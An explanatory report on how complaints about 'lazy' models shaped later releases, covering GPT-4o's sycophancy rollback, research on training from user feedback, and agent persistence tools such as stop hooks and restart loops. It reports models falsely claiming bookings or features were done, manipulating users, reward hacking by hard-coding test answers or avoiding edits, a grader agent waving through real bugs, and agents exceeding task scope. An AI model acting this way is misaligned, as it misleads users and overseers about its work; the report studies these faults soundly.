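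For editing code, a model that did the job well was worth using even if it sometimes stopped too early in a long text. Liang reported that Aider and the coding agent Cline had both made the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet their default within four days of its release, while other users were complaining that it stopped halfway. The model had a top score on Aider's code-editing benchmark, and one programmer who sent it 44.8 million tokens in a day had to warn it only three or four times that it might be overwriting important code.

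## April and May 2025: the routes from a complaint to a model

Aider and Cline could only choose among models that companies had already released. Companies mostly don't disclose how they decide what to release, but OpenAI described its process in spring 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Sycophancy is a different fault from laziness, but a release process that misses one could miss the other for similar reasons.

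### How OpenAI made and approved the update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model. They fine-tune a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

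Each candidate then goes through four kinds of review:

1. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and other subjects.
2. Experienced staff talk to it and judge how it behaves. OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations check for harmful answers and can block a release.
4. A/B tests give it to a small number of users and record their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and how they use ChatGPT.

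The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. Changing the weight on ratings therefore changes which kind of reply the model learns to give, even though users' tastes stay the same.

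In an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It adds that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

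The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the team had only its own judgment to set against good evaluation scores and A/B results. OpenAI released HH anyway and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. Users began complaining at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users had favored the update in the A/B test, but soon afterwards they complained about it in public. One possible reason is that people enjoy compliments at first but become irritated when they are repeated.

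The restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI would have faced a similar trade-off if it had withdrawn GPT-4 Turbo in December 2023. Returning to the standard GPT-4 would have undone any new laziness, but it would also have doubled the price of output for developers and made the context window much smaller.

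### Exit, voice and five routes

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the company loses money but doesn't learn what is wrong. Customers who complain can describe the fault, but the company can ignore them more easily, especially if they have nowhere else to go. Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

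In late 2023 GPT-4 Turbo had no equally capable rival, so unhappy users mostly complained instead of switching to another model. Their dissatisfaction could influence a later model through five routes.

| Route | Who is heard | How fast it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaints | People who post, especially those with many followers | Days for a rollback, weeks or months for new training | The system prompt, the version in use, the aims of the next update |
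| Direct reports | People who flag a reply or write to the company | Days for a simple bug, otherwise by the next update | Bug fixes and the tests for later versions |
| Ratings used in training | The minority who click a button or choose between replies | Hours in the fastest systems, otherwise by the next update | The model's weights |
| Usage and A/B data | Everyone in the test, including people who never complain | As long as the test takes | Which candidate the company releases |
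| Customers leaving | People who have an alternative, especially large customers | Usually months | The company's priorities and spending |

**Public complaints** are the route with the best evidence for 2023–2024. OpenAI answered them on X about ten days after the most widely quoted posts and released the January snapshot seven weeks later. OpenAI reacted faster in 2025 partly because it had a recent version to restore.

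Faults that fit in a screenshot are easier to report by this route. In April 2025, one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Matthew Wensing's list of weeks was just as easy to understand. It is harder to show strangers that a model dropped one method from a 2,000-line file, even if that fault causes more trouble.

**Direct reports from users** can reach senior people and still have little immediate effect. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company released HH the following month.

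User reports are more useful if the company turns them into tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and found 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. A similar test for laziness would run requests that had produced placeholders on every new candidate model. OpenAI employees asked the public for examples in July and November 2023, so they could have built such a test, but there is no evidence that they did.

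Developers depended heavily on these first two routes, because OpenAI did not train on API data by default. They had to post in public, contact OpenAI, publish a benchmark as Paul Gauthier did, or switch to another provider. Yet they often had the best evidence, because they could test a named snapshot.

**User ratings** had helped train an OpenAI model by spring 2024. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released in May 2024. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data barely improved on internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

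GPT-4o also did much better than the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo on Aider's refactoring benchmark. But it was a new model that differed in many ways, so the ratings may not have contributed to the improvement. There is also no evidence that ratings shaped the January snapshot.

**Usage and A/B data** were also available in 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired a company early that year to track how often people used the chatbot. In December 2023, OpenAI described A/B tests as part of its release decisions, Search Engine Journal reported. These data may not have favoured complete answers. Someone who gets all 50 lines of code at once sends one message, while someone who gets a template and has to ask twice more sends three, so counting messages would make the lazy model look three times as popular. Counting the people who come back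 the next day might show no difference until users give up.

**Customers leaving** had little visible effect on OpenAI in 2023–2024, when most API requests for GPT-4 were moving to the model people were complaining about.

Competition had a clearer effect later. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on LM Arena and Anthropic had moved ahead among corporate customers, Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reports that Altman also called for "better use of user signals" in his memo to staff. The threat of users leaving had made OpenAI more interested in ratings, the kind of data that had contributed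 to the sycophancy problem.

Voice can also influence a company without getting people exactly what they want. In August 2025, users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). By then, according to Fortune (2026), the company had taken the preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

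### What happens when developers train on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

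This is a serious problem if ratings are meant to reward finished work, because a false report of success can earn the same rating as finishing the task. In another task, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so an average across all users could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often this would happen in a real product.

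Meta tested a similar method on real users of its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. They then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

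| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounted to only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. People often sent a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Replies hardly changed in length, so users probably sent the extra hearts for a warmer tone rather than fuller answers.

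Meta's reward model could also help decide which models to release. Han and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of A/B tests on ten earlier models, and the correlation was 0.95. They suggest using the reward model to block releases that would reduce hearts, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

They also found that people who gave a larger share of thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to stay. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, the odds that a person was still active in the second week were 7% lower. These people may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that bad replies drove them away.

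Feedback buttons capture little of what users think, because only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, according to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *DRIFT* instead used follow-up messages from 88,920 conversations. GPT-4 had labelled 12% of these conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. For each complaint, the model being trained saw the complaint and wrote a new version of the reply that had prompted it. Training then made the new reply more likely and the old one less likely. On WildBench, a test made from difficult requests by real users, the smaller of the two models trained this way improved from 48.7 to 51.7 and the larger from 55.1 to 58.3.

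When the researchers used a different method to train the smaller model towards replies that users had praised, its score fell to 37.9. The two methods differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that complaints are better training data than praise.

Liu, Zhang and Choi had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They used a stronger model to rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained on the rewrites. This helped with short questions but not with the longer ones in WildBench. Wang and colleagues also trained their models to avoid the bad replies, which may explain why they got better results.

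The complaints are also hard to find automatically. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out messages containing feedback, it found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it picked contained no feedback. Some messages are ambiguous even to a person. One user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", both praising the reply and pointing out that it had stopped too soon.

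*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to find the part of a reply that a user objected to. The model calculates how likely each token of its reply was, first without the user's complaint and then with it. Training discourages the tokens that become less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for only "YES" or "NO", gets a longer sentence, and complains. Suppose a lazy reply contains a placeholder whose first token has a probability of 30% without the complaint and 3% with it. That token's score is the natural logarithm of 0.03 ÷ 0.30, or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to write it. The working code around the placeholder might score near zero.

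Cursor trains its models on how programmers react to them during ordinary work. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 points if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. The model therefore earns more by suggesting nothing when *p* is below 25%.

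The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly the same number as before and had fewer useless ones to reject. User feedback had led to a model that did less, which was probably an improvement in this case.

The same approach caused trouble with Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and at one point Composer learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written.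 Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

This comes closer to explaining laziness than anything OpenAI has published about GPT-4 Turbo. The scoring made avoiding work safer than trying, even though nobody at Cursor wanted a model that avoided work, and its users presumably didn't either. OpenAI could have made a similar mistake in 2023, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

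### Did the GPT-4 complaints act as selection?

Selection requires variants that differ, a choice that depends on the difference, and a link that carries the difference forward.

The released versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored differently on Aider's refactoring tasks. By 2025 OpenAI was making many candidate models for a single update, but it hasn't said how many it made for the one in January 2024.

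The evidence that complaints affected which model OpenAI chose to release is mixed. Its January announcement shows that it wanted more complete answers, very probably because of the complaints. But OpenAI has not said that it checked how often candidate models skipped code, or that it rejected any for doing so.

Carry-over is the weakest part of the case, because Aider's April results are evidence against it. GPT-4o did better in May, but no known test, reward or set of examples connects that result to the earlier complaints.

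The complaints probably caused an update, but the public evidence doesn't show that the complaints selected for models that finish whole tasks. The simpler explanation is that engineers heard about a defect and tried to repair it, which fits OpenAI's statement in December 2023 that it was looking into "fixing it".

A deliberate repair can still involve selection. OpenAI's engineers selected among models if they trained several candidates and released the one that left the fewest placeholders, but not if they only wrote new examples of complete code for fine-tuning.

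OpenAI's engineers may also have changed the reward used in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several replies to the same request and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in future. If the reward penalises placeholders, complete replies score higher many thousands of times, and the model's weights change to favour them. This is also selection, but the reward selects among replies within one training run. The engineers would have used the complaints to decide what to penalise. OpenAI's 2025 account describes reinforcement learning as a normal part of its updates, so this may well have happened in January 2024, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

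The effect lasts only if the developer keeps using the penalty or a test for the same fault. In May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let behaviour problems block a launch. If it kept that promise, a few days of complaints led to a test for every later candidate model. OpenAI made no similar public promise about laziness in 2024.

### Missing code and unneeded code

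Selection by complaint only works on faults that people notice, and a missing function is usually easier to notice than an unneeded one, because the program fails without it or a placeholder marks the gap. If the model adds a function nobody asked for, the program may still work perfectly. The extra work comes later, when someone has to read the added code, test it or work out why it is there.

Suppose users notice 80% of omissions and 20% of unneeded additions. A model that makes five of each in 100 tasks will draw four complaints about omissions and one about additions. If the developer keeps adjusting the model until the two kinds of complaint are equally common, the model will make four unneeded additions for every omission, and the developer might believe it had found a fair balance.

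The percentages are invented, and the difference can go the other way. A model can drop code without leaving a comment, or report success after a failure, as the simulated booking assistant did. People also notice excess when it gets in their way. Aider's users complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's long replies in 2024 because the replies hit the output limit. Cursor's users could reject an unwanted suggestion as soon as it appeared.

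How a company records feedback matters just as much. Complaints tend to reveal missing work, but a score based only on the edits a model makes can hide it, as happened with Composer. Counting how many edits stay in the code can reward unneeded work, because an unneeded function that nobody notices stays and counts as a success.

Longer tasks may make this harder. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents work for hours on their own, users will give feedback less often, but that it will be clearer because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A user will probably still notice if the requested feature doesn't work, but one unneeded function among several thousand new lines will be much harder to find.

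## 2025: from complete answers to agents told to keep working

The complaints of 2023 were mostly about single replies that left something out. By 2025, developers were giving models tools and letting them work through a task in many steps. A common problem now was that agents stopped before the task was complete.

### From a whole answer to a finished task

In a chat, the model writes one reply and the user decides what happens next. An agent works in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, for example to run a command or edit a file. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop usually ends when the model writes a message without a tool call.

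An agent can therefore stop too early at any step. Suppose a repair takes 40 steps, and at each one the model has a 2% chance of writing a summary instead of continuing. A chat user wouldn't notice a habit this rare, but the agent would finish only about 45% of such repairs (0.98⁴⁰). If the chance per step fell to 0.5%, it would finish about 82%.

Writing complete answers doesn't by itself make a system pursue a goal. A model listing Matthew Wensing's 23 weeks only has to keep writing until it reaches the last one. An agent repairing a program has to check whether the program works, try something else if it doesn't, and stop when it does. A model could be good at the first task and bad at the second. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been the reverse, since it did well as an agent despite complaints about unfinished texts.

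The harness can also account for much of an agent's persistence. A script that runs the tests and calls the model again until they pass will keep the work going even if the model makes only one small edit per call. So an agent could keep going because of its training, its instructions or the software around it.

### Instructions to keep going

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025. The company's prompting guide, *Using GPT-4.1*, recommends three reminders for every agent's prompt. In one, developers tell the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and to end its turn only when it is sure. OpenAI wanted this reminder to keep the model from handing control back too soon. In the other two, developers tell the model to use its tools instead of guessing and, optionally, to plan before each tool call.

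OpenAI reported that the three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". The benchmark consists of real problems from open-source projects, and a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI reported that asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, but gave no separate figure for persistence. It also didn't say whether the 20% gain was in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's test setup, so without the reminders it would have solved about 35% if the gain was in points, or 46% if it was relative.

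The full prompt behind OpenAI's best score was more insistent. It told the model never to end its turn without solving the problem, and to make every tool call it announced. GPT-4.1 had presumably sometimes described the next step and then stopped, much as a chatbot might tell the user to do the work. In OpenAI's sample output, the model first writes that a bug report reading "Typerror" is too vague and lists what it needs to find out. It then requests a list of the project's files and starts looking.

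Users copied OpenAI's sentence about keeping going into their own prompts. *4.1 Beast Mode v3.1*, a shared prompt for coding with GPT-4.1, opens with that sentence and includes an instruction to check off every item before stopping.

OpenAI kept the sentence for GPT-5. The *GPT 5 prompting guide* recommends it, along with a higher reasoning setting, to developers who want the model to ask fewer clarifying questions and hand back less work. The guide also includes prompts that do the opposite by limiting how much information the model gathers before acting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet*, GPT-5 was thorough by default, and developers could restrain it by limiting tool calls.

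GPT-5.1 again needed prompting to finish tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that the model could be too concise to give complete answers and "may end prematurely" on long tasks. The guide suggests a prompt telling the model to be "extremely biased for action". If a user asks whether to make a change and the model thinks the answer is yes, the prompt tells it to make the change.

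That would please someone tired of typing "please do it", but it would be a nasty surprise for someone who asked "Should we delete the old customer table?" and wanted to hear the arguments. An instruction that keeps a model from stopping too early can also make it do more than the user asked.

The guide also shows how the meaning of a complete reply had changed. Its sample prompt for a coding agent tells the model never to put full method bodies in its final message. Leaving them out of a chat reply in 2023 would have been lazy, but an agent has already written the code into the user's files.

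### Anthropic's list of unfinished features

In its own experiments, Anthropic saw Claude stop tasks early. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* explains that Claude sometimes tried to wrap up as it approached the limit of its context window. The guide suggests telling Claude in the prompt that the harness will shorten the history automatically, so it shouldn't stop early to save space.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described the problem in projects that took many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. When Anthropic asked an agent to build a copy of the claude.ai website, it often attempted everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half-built. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the work existed and "declare the job done", because it had no record of what was missing.

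Anthropic addressed this problem by having the agent work from a written list of unfinished work. In the first session, the agent turned the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, such as a button that starts a new chat, with steps for testing each one. It marked them all as failing. In later sessions, the agent read a progress log and the history of changes, then worked through the list a little at a time.

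The model still had to mark the features honestly. Fode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarises another problem Anthropic found, which was that agents often marked a feature as complete without testing it the way a user would. The list therefore replaced one judgment about the whole project with about 200 small ones, which are easier to check but can still be wrong. Anthropic didn't report how often agents stopped early with and without the list.

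In a later post, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown such strong "context anxiety", the company's term for wrapping up work near the supposed context limit, that shortening the history wasn't enough. The harness had to clear the context completely and give a written summary to a fresh agent. The behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets, though it didn't say what had changed in training.

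### Restart loops

Some users simply ignored the model's decision to stop. In July 2025, Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, published a technique named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form it is one line:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line sends a file of instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sends it again each time the agent exits. Every run starts with an empty context window, so the plan and results have to be saved in files. Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* recommends doing one item from the to-do list per run. If the agent stops early, the next run can continue the unfinished work.

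Restarting did not get rid of placeholders. Huntley used the loop to build a programming language and complained that Claude had an "inherent bias" towards minimal and placeholder implementations. The prompt eventually included a ban on these in capital letters, with a threat to yell at the model. Huntley warned that the model might still ignore the ban at first, and suggested using extra runs to search for placeholders and add them to the to-do list.

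The loop had other problems. An agent would sometimes miss an existing feature when searching the code and build it again. Huntley also occasionally woke up to a program that no longer compiled. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes "overbaking", where a loop that runs for too long produces odd features such as support for post-quantum cryptography. This can happen because the one-line version has no check for whether the work is finished and runs until a person stops it.

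### A stop hook, step by step

A stop hook is a script that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to finish. The following example is a shortened version of one in Claude Fast's *Claude Code Stop Hook*, for a JavaScript project whose tests run with the command `npm test`:

```python
import json, subprocess, sys

event = json.load(sys.stdin)
if event.get("stop_hook_active"):
    sys.exit(0)

tests = subprocess.run(["npm", "test"], capture_output=True)
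if tests.returncode != 0:
    print(json.dumps({
        "decision": "block",
        "reason": "Tests are failing. Fix them before completing.",
    }))
```

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a login bug, and the agent edits a file and writes that the bug is fixed. With Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* as a guide to the order of events, this is what happens:

1. Claude Code detects that the model has finished responding and starts the script. It passes along some data, including a flag called `stop_hook_active`, which is false for now.
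2. The script runs the tests. If they pass, it prints nothing and the agent stops as usual.
3. If a test fails, the script prints a decision to block the stop, together with a reason.
4. Claude Code sends the reason to the model, which goes back to work.
5. When the model tries to finish again, Claude Code runs the script a second time, now with the flag set to true. The script exits at once, and the agent stops.

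This hook's script doesn't run the tests at step 5, so the agent can stop after its second attempt even if they still fail. Claude Fast is therefore wrong to write that with the hook Claude "literally cannot stop responding until tests pass".

Anthropic had warned developers to check the flag so that Claude Code wouldn't run indefinitely. If a script never checks it, Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between. An agent that makes at least one tool call after each block would never reach that limit, and could keep spending money on a problem it can't solve.

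Some completion checks use a model instead of a script. Claude Code can ask a Claude model whether all the tasks are complete and, if not, use the model's answer as the agent's next instruction. In the simpler version, the checking model can't see more than it is given, because it can't open files or run tests, so it may accept a confident but false report. A more elaborate version that can open files and run tests is still experimental.

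Hooks of this kind soon became ready-made features. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, uses a stop hook to send the original prompt back to the model. The user can set a maximum number of rounds and a phrase, such as "DONE", that signals completion. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a `/goal` command on 30 April 2026. The command keeps the agent working until it reaches the goal, runs out of its token budget or the developer steps in. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends it for work with "a verifiable stopping condition".

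Claude Code's own `/goal` command followed on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ's *Claude Code goal command guide*. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small model checks after each turn whether the user's condition has been met.

| Method | When the model tries to stop | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence instruction | It stops | The model's own judgment |
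| Restart loop | A script starts a new run with the same prompt | A person |
| Stop hook above | A script runs the tests and reports any failure | Passing tests, or the model's second attempt to stop |
| `/goal` in Claude Code | A small model checks the user's condition | The condition holds, the small model judges it impossible, or an error clears the goal |

Stop hooks can also count how often an agent tries to quit, and such counts became evidence in the 2026 dispute over Claude Code.

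### Agents that do too much

A model that finishes more of its work may also do more than the user wanted, and a benchmark won't always show it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, which must have scored about 33%. OpenAI credited the gain partly to a better ability to "finish a task", in a passage quoted in IT Brew's *How to instruct an OpenAI LLM* (2025). (IT Brew gives GPT-4o's score as 21.4%, but that is the difference between the two models' scores.) But the benchmark only checks whether a repair passes the tests, so an agent can score well while making changes that nobody asked for.

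Later models had problems with both stopping too early and doing more than they were asked. *Official Claude Prompting*, by prosperinai, describes Claude Opus 4.5 as prone to overengineering, such as creating extra files. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "early stopping" in long agent prompts as a topic for Claude Haiku 5.5 and "task scope" as one for Claude Opus 5. Developers who use both of these models may need to tell Haiku 5.5 to keep working and Opus 5 to stay within the task.

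Sometimes a developer builds the extra work into the harness. For its later experiments, Anthropic used one agent to plan, one to write the code and one to test it. The prompt asked for a video game maker with four main features, including a level editor and a playable test mode. The planner had been told to be ambitious, and it expanded this into 16 features, among them music, an AI level designer and links for sharing games. The engineer running the experiment wanted an ambitious result, but someone who wanted only the four features might call it overreach, because they would have to pay for and maintain the other twelve.

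### False claims that the work is done

In the same experiment, Anthropic also had a single agent build the game maker, and the result only looked finished. The program opened normally and seemed to have the right parts, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The fault was in the code connecting the characters to the game, and nothing on the screen showed it. A person found it by trying to play.

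Anthropic's agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate testing agent eventually helped. In early runs it found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. It graded sensibly only after several rounds of changes to its prompt. The game built with all three agents was playable, but it cost more than 20 times as much as the one built by a lone agent. This compares only one run of each, so it doesn't show how often a lone agent would have failed.

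Premature claims can be common, since they ended 71% of the incomplete runs in BABA-Bench. Its agents handled patients' cases, though, so the figure for programming could be quite different.

Instructions to persist might make false claims more likely. If a model can't solve a problem but its prompt forbids it to stop until it does, it can keep trying in vain or falsely report success. With Anthropic's newer completion checks, the agent can also stop if the checking model marks a condition as impossible. Nobody appears to have measured whether this leads to more honest reports.

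### Code written only to pass tests

Tests catch many false claims, but an agent can satisfy a test without doing the task. Suppose the only test of the order-totalling function from the background section uses one small file, in which Ana spent 30 and Ben spent 12.50. This version passes:

```python
def totals_by_customer(path):
    return {"Ana": 30.0, "Ben": 12.5}
```

It is wrong for almost every other file, and in one respect it is worse than a placeholder, because the tests report success.

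Developers can make such shortcuts harder. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-4.1 warned the model that its work also had to pass hidden tests. A stop hook like the one above lacks this protection because the agent can read and edit the tests the hook runs. One of Claude Fast's variants includes an option meant to let the check pass when the project has no tests, so an agent might be able to pass it by deleting them all.

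### SlopCodeBench: copying instead of restructuring

Code can pass tests legitimately and still be hard to maintain. SlopCodeBench measures this by making agents extend their own programs. Its 20 problems are divided into 93 checkpoints, each of which adds requirements to the program from the previous checkpoint. Orlanski ran four models on it in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor GPT-5.2-Codex from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, and GLM-4.7.

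All four copied code where a programmer would probably have restructured it, so anyone who later fixes a bug in one copy has to know that the other exists. Duplicated blocks made up about 9% of the code from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and nearly 25% of the code from GLM-4.7. In one problem, Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function that reads numbers in a circuit description. The next checkpoint required the program to also accept "X" for an unknown value. Opus 4.5 copied the function and changed a few lines. It never merged the two versions, although it added more than 4,500 lines over the rest of the problem.

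New code also accumulated in a few large functions. Orlanski measured this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality in which 0 means that all functions are the same size and 1 means that one function contains all the code. With size counted in statements, the coefficient rose from 0.51–0.53 at the start to 0.56–0.59 at the end. The change is fairly modest, and Orlanski gives no comparison with human programmers, whose code also tends to get messier as requirements are added. The agents' prompt told them only to solve the problem, so some might have produced tidier code if asked.

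Orlanski calls the agents lazy for copying code, which produces more of it than necessary, whereas this report uses the word for models that leave out part of a task. The agents did often fail to meet the requirements, with the best result being 10.8% of checkpoints passed, but missing features are a separate fault from duplicated code. These models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better on both.

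### User demand or training on checkable tasks?

Companies built agents that finished more of their work, as users wanted, but training could have produced such agents even without complaints. For many programming tasks, developers can check the result automatically and use that check as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug eight times. Three attempts only describe a possible fix, three change the code but fail the tests, and two pass. A pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts the average from each score, which gives the two successes +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. Training then makes attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. Over many thousands of bugs, the model learns not to stop at describing a fix, even without user complaints.

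Here, tests rather than users determine which answers are rewarded. A model will usually lose its reward if it leaves a placeholder in a function that the tests cover. It loses nothing for placeholders elsewhere, duplicated code, or unneeded edits that don't break anything, and it can earn full reward with a hard-coded answer.

That matches the faults of 2025 fairly well. Agents finished more repairs, but they also copied functions instead of restructuring them. Huntley similarly suggested that Claude left placeholders because its training had rewarded code that compiles. He was guessing from outside Anthropic, but placeholders do usually compile.

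OpenAI also provided some direct evidence that training played a role. It wrote that it had emphasised a wide range of "agentic problem-solving trajectories", or worked examples of tool use, when it trained GPT-4.1. Comparing how often a model stopped early before and after such training would provide much better evidence.

User demand had a clearer effect on prompts and harnesses. OpenAI said the advice in its GPT-5.1 guide came from internal testing and work with partners building agents for real products. Anthropic took the idea and name of its Ralph Loop plugin from a technique that had spread among users who found it helpful. The plugin changed the software around the model, but not necessarily the model's weights.

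There is much less evidence connecting any of this to the complaints of 2023. OpenAI's guides to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 present persistence as a way to get better results from agents and don't trace it to the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. No published test, reward or training set connects the two either. Still, OpenAI may well have remembered the earlier trouble, and a programmer who objected to "add logic here" in 2023 plainly wanted something similar to one who told an agent to keep going in 2025.

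Companies also had reasons besides user complaints to make models finish whole tasks. They could raise their public scores on SWE-bench Verified by finishing whole repairs, and an agent that completes a job is worth more to any company selling one. Anthropic, which wasn't the target of the 2023 complaints, also worked to stop its agents from quitting early.

Agents would therefore probably have become more persistent even if nobody had called GPT-4 lazy. The complaints may have mattered more for work that programs cannot easily check, such as a long report or a full list of options, because companies have to rely on people to notice what is missing. If premature stopping had become much rarer in programming but not in that kind of work, training on checkable tasks would be the better explanation. A similar improvement in both would make it more plausible that users influenced the change.

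## 2026: the Claude Code complaints and Anthropic's account of the causes

In spring 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had begun to cut corners and stop before finishing its work. This time a user published detailed logs, and the company explained what had gone wrong.

### Stella Laurenzo's issue
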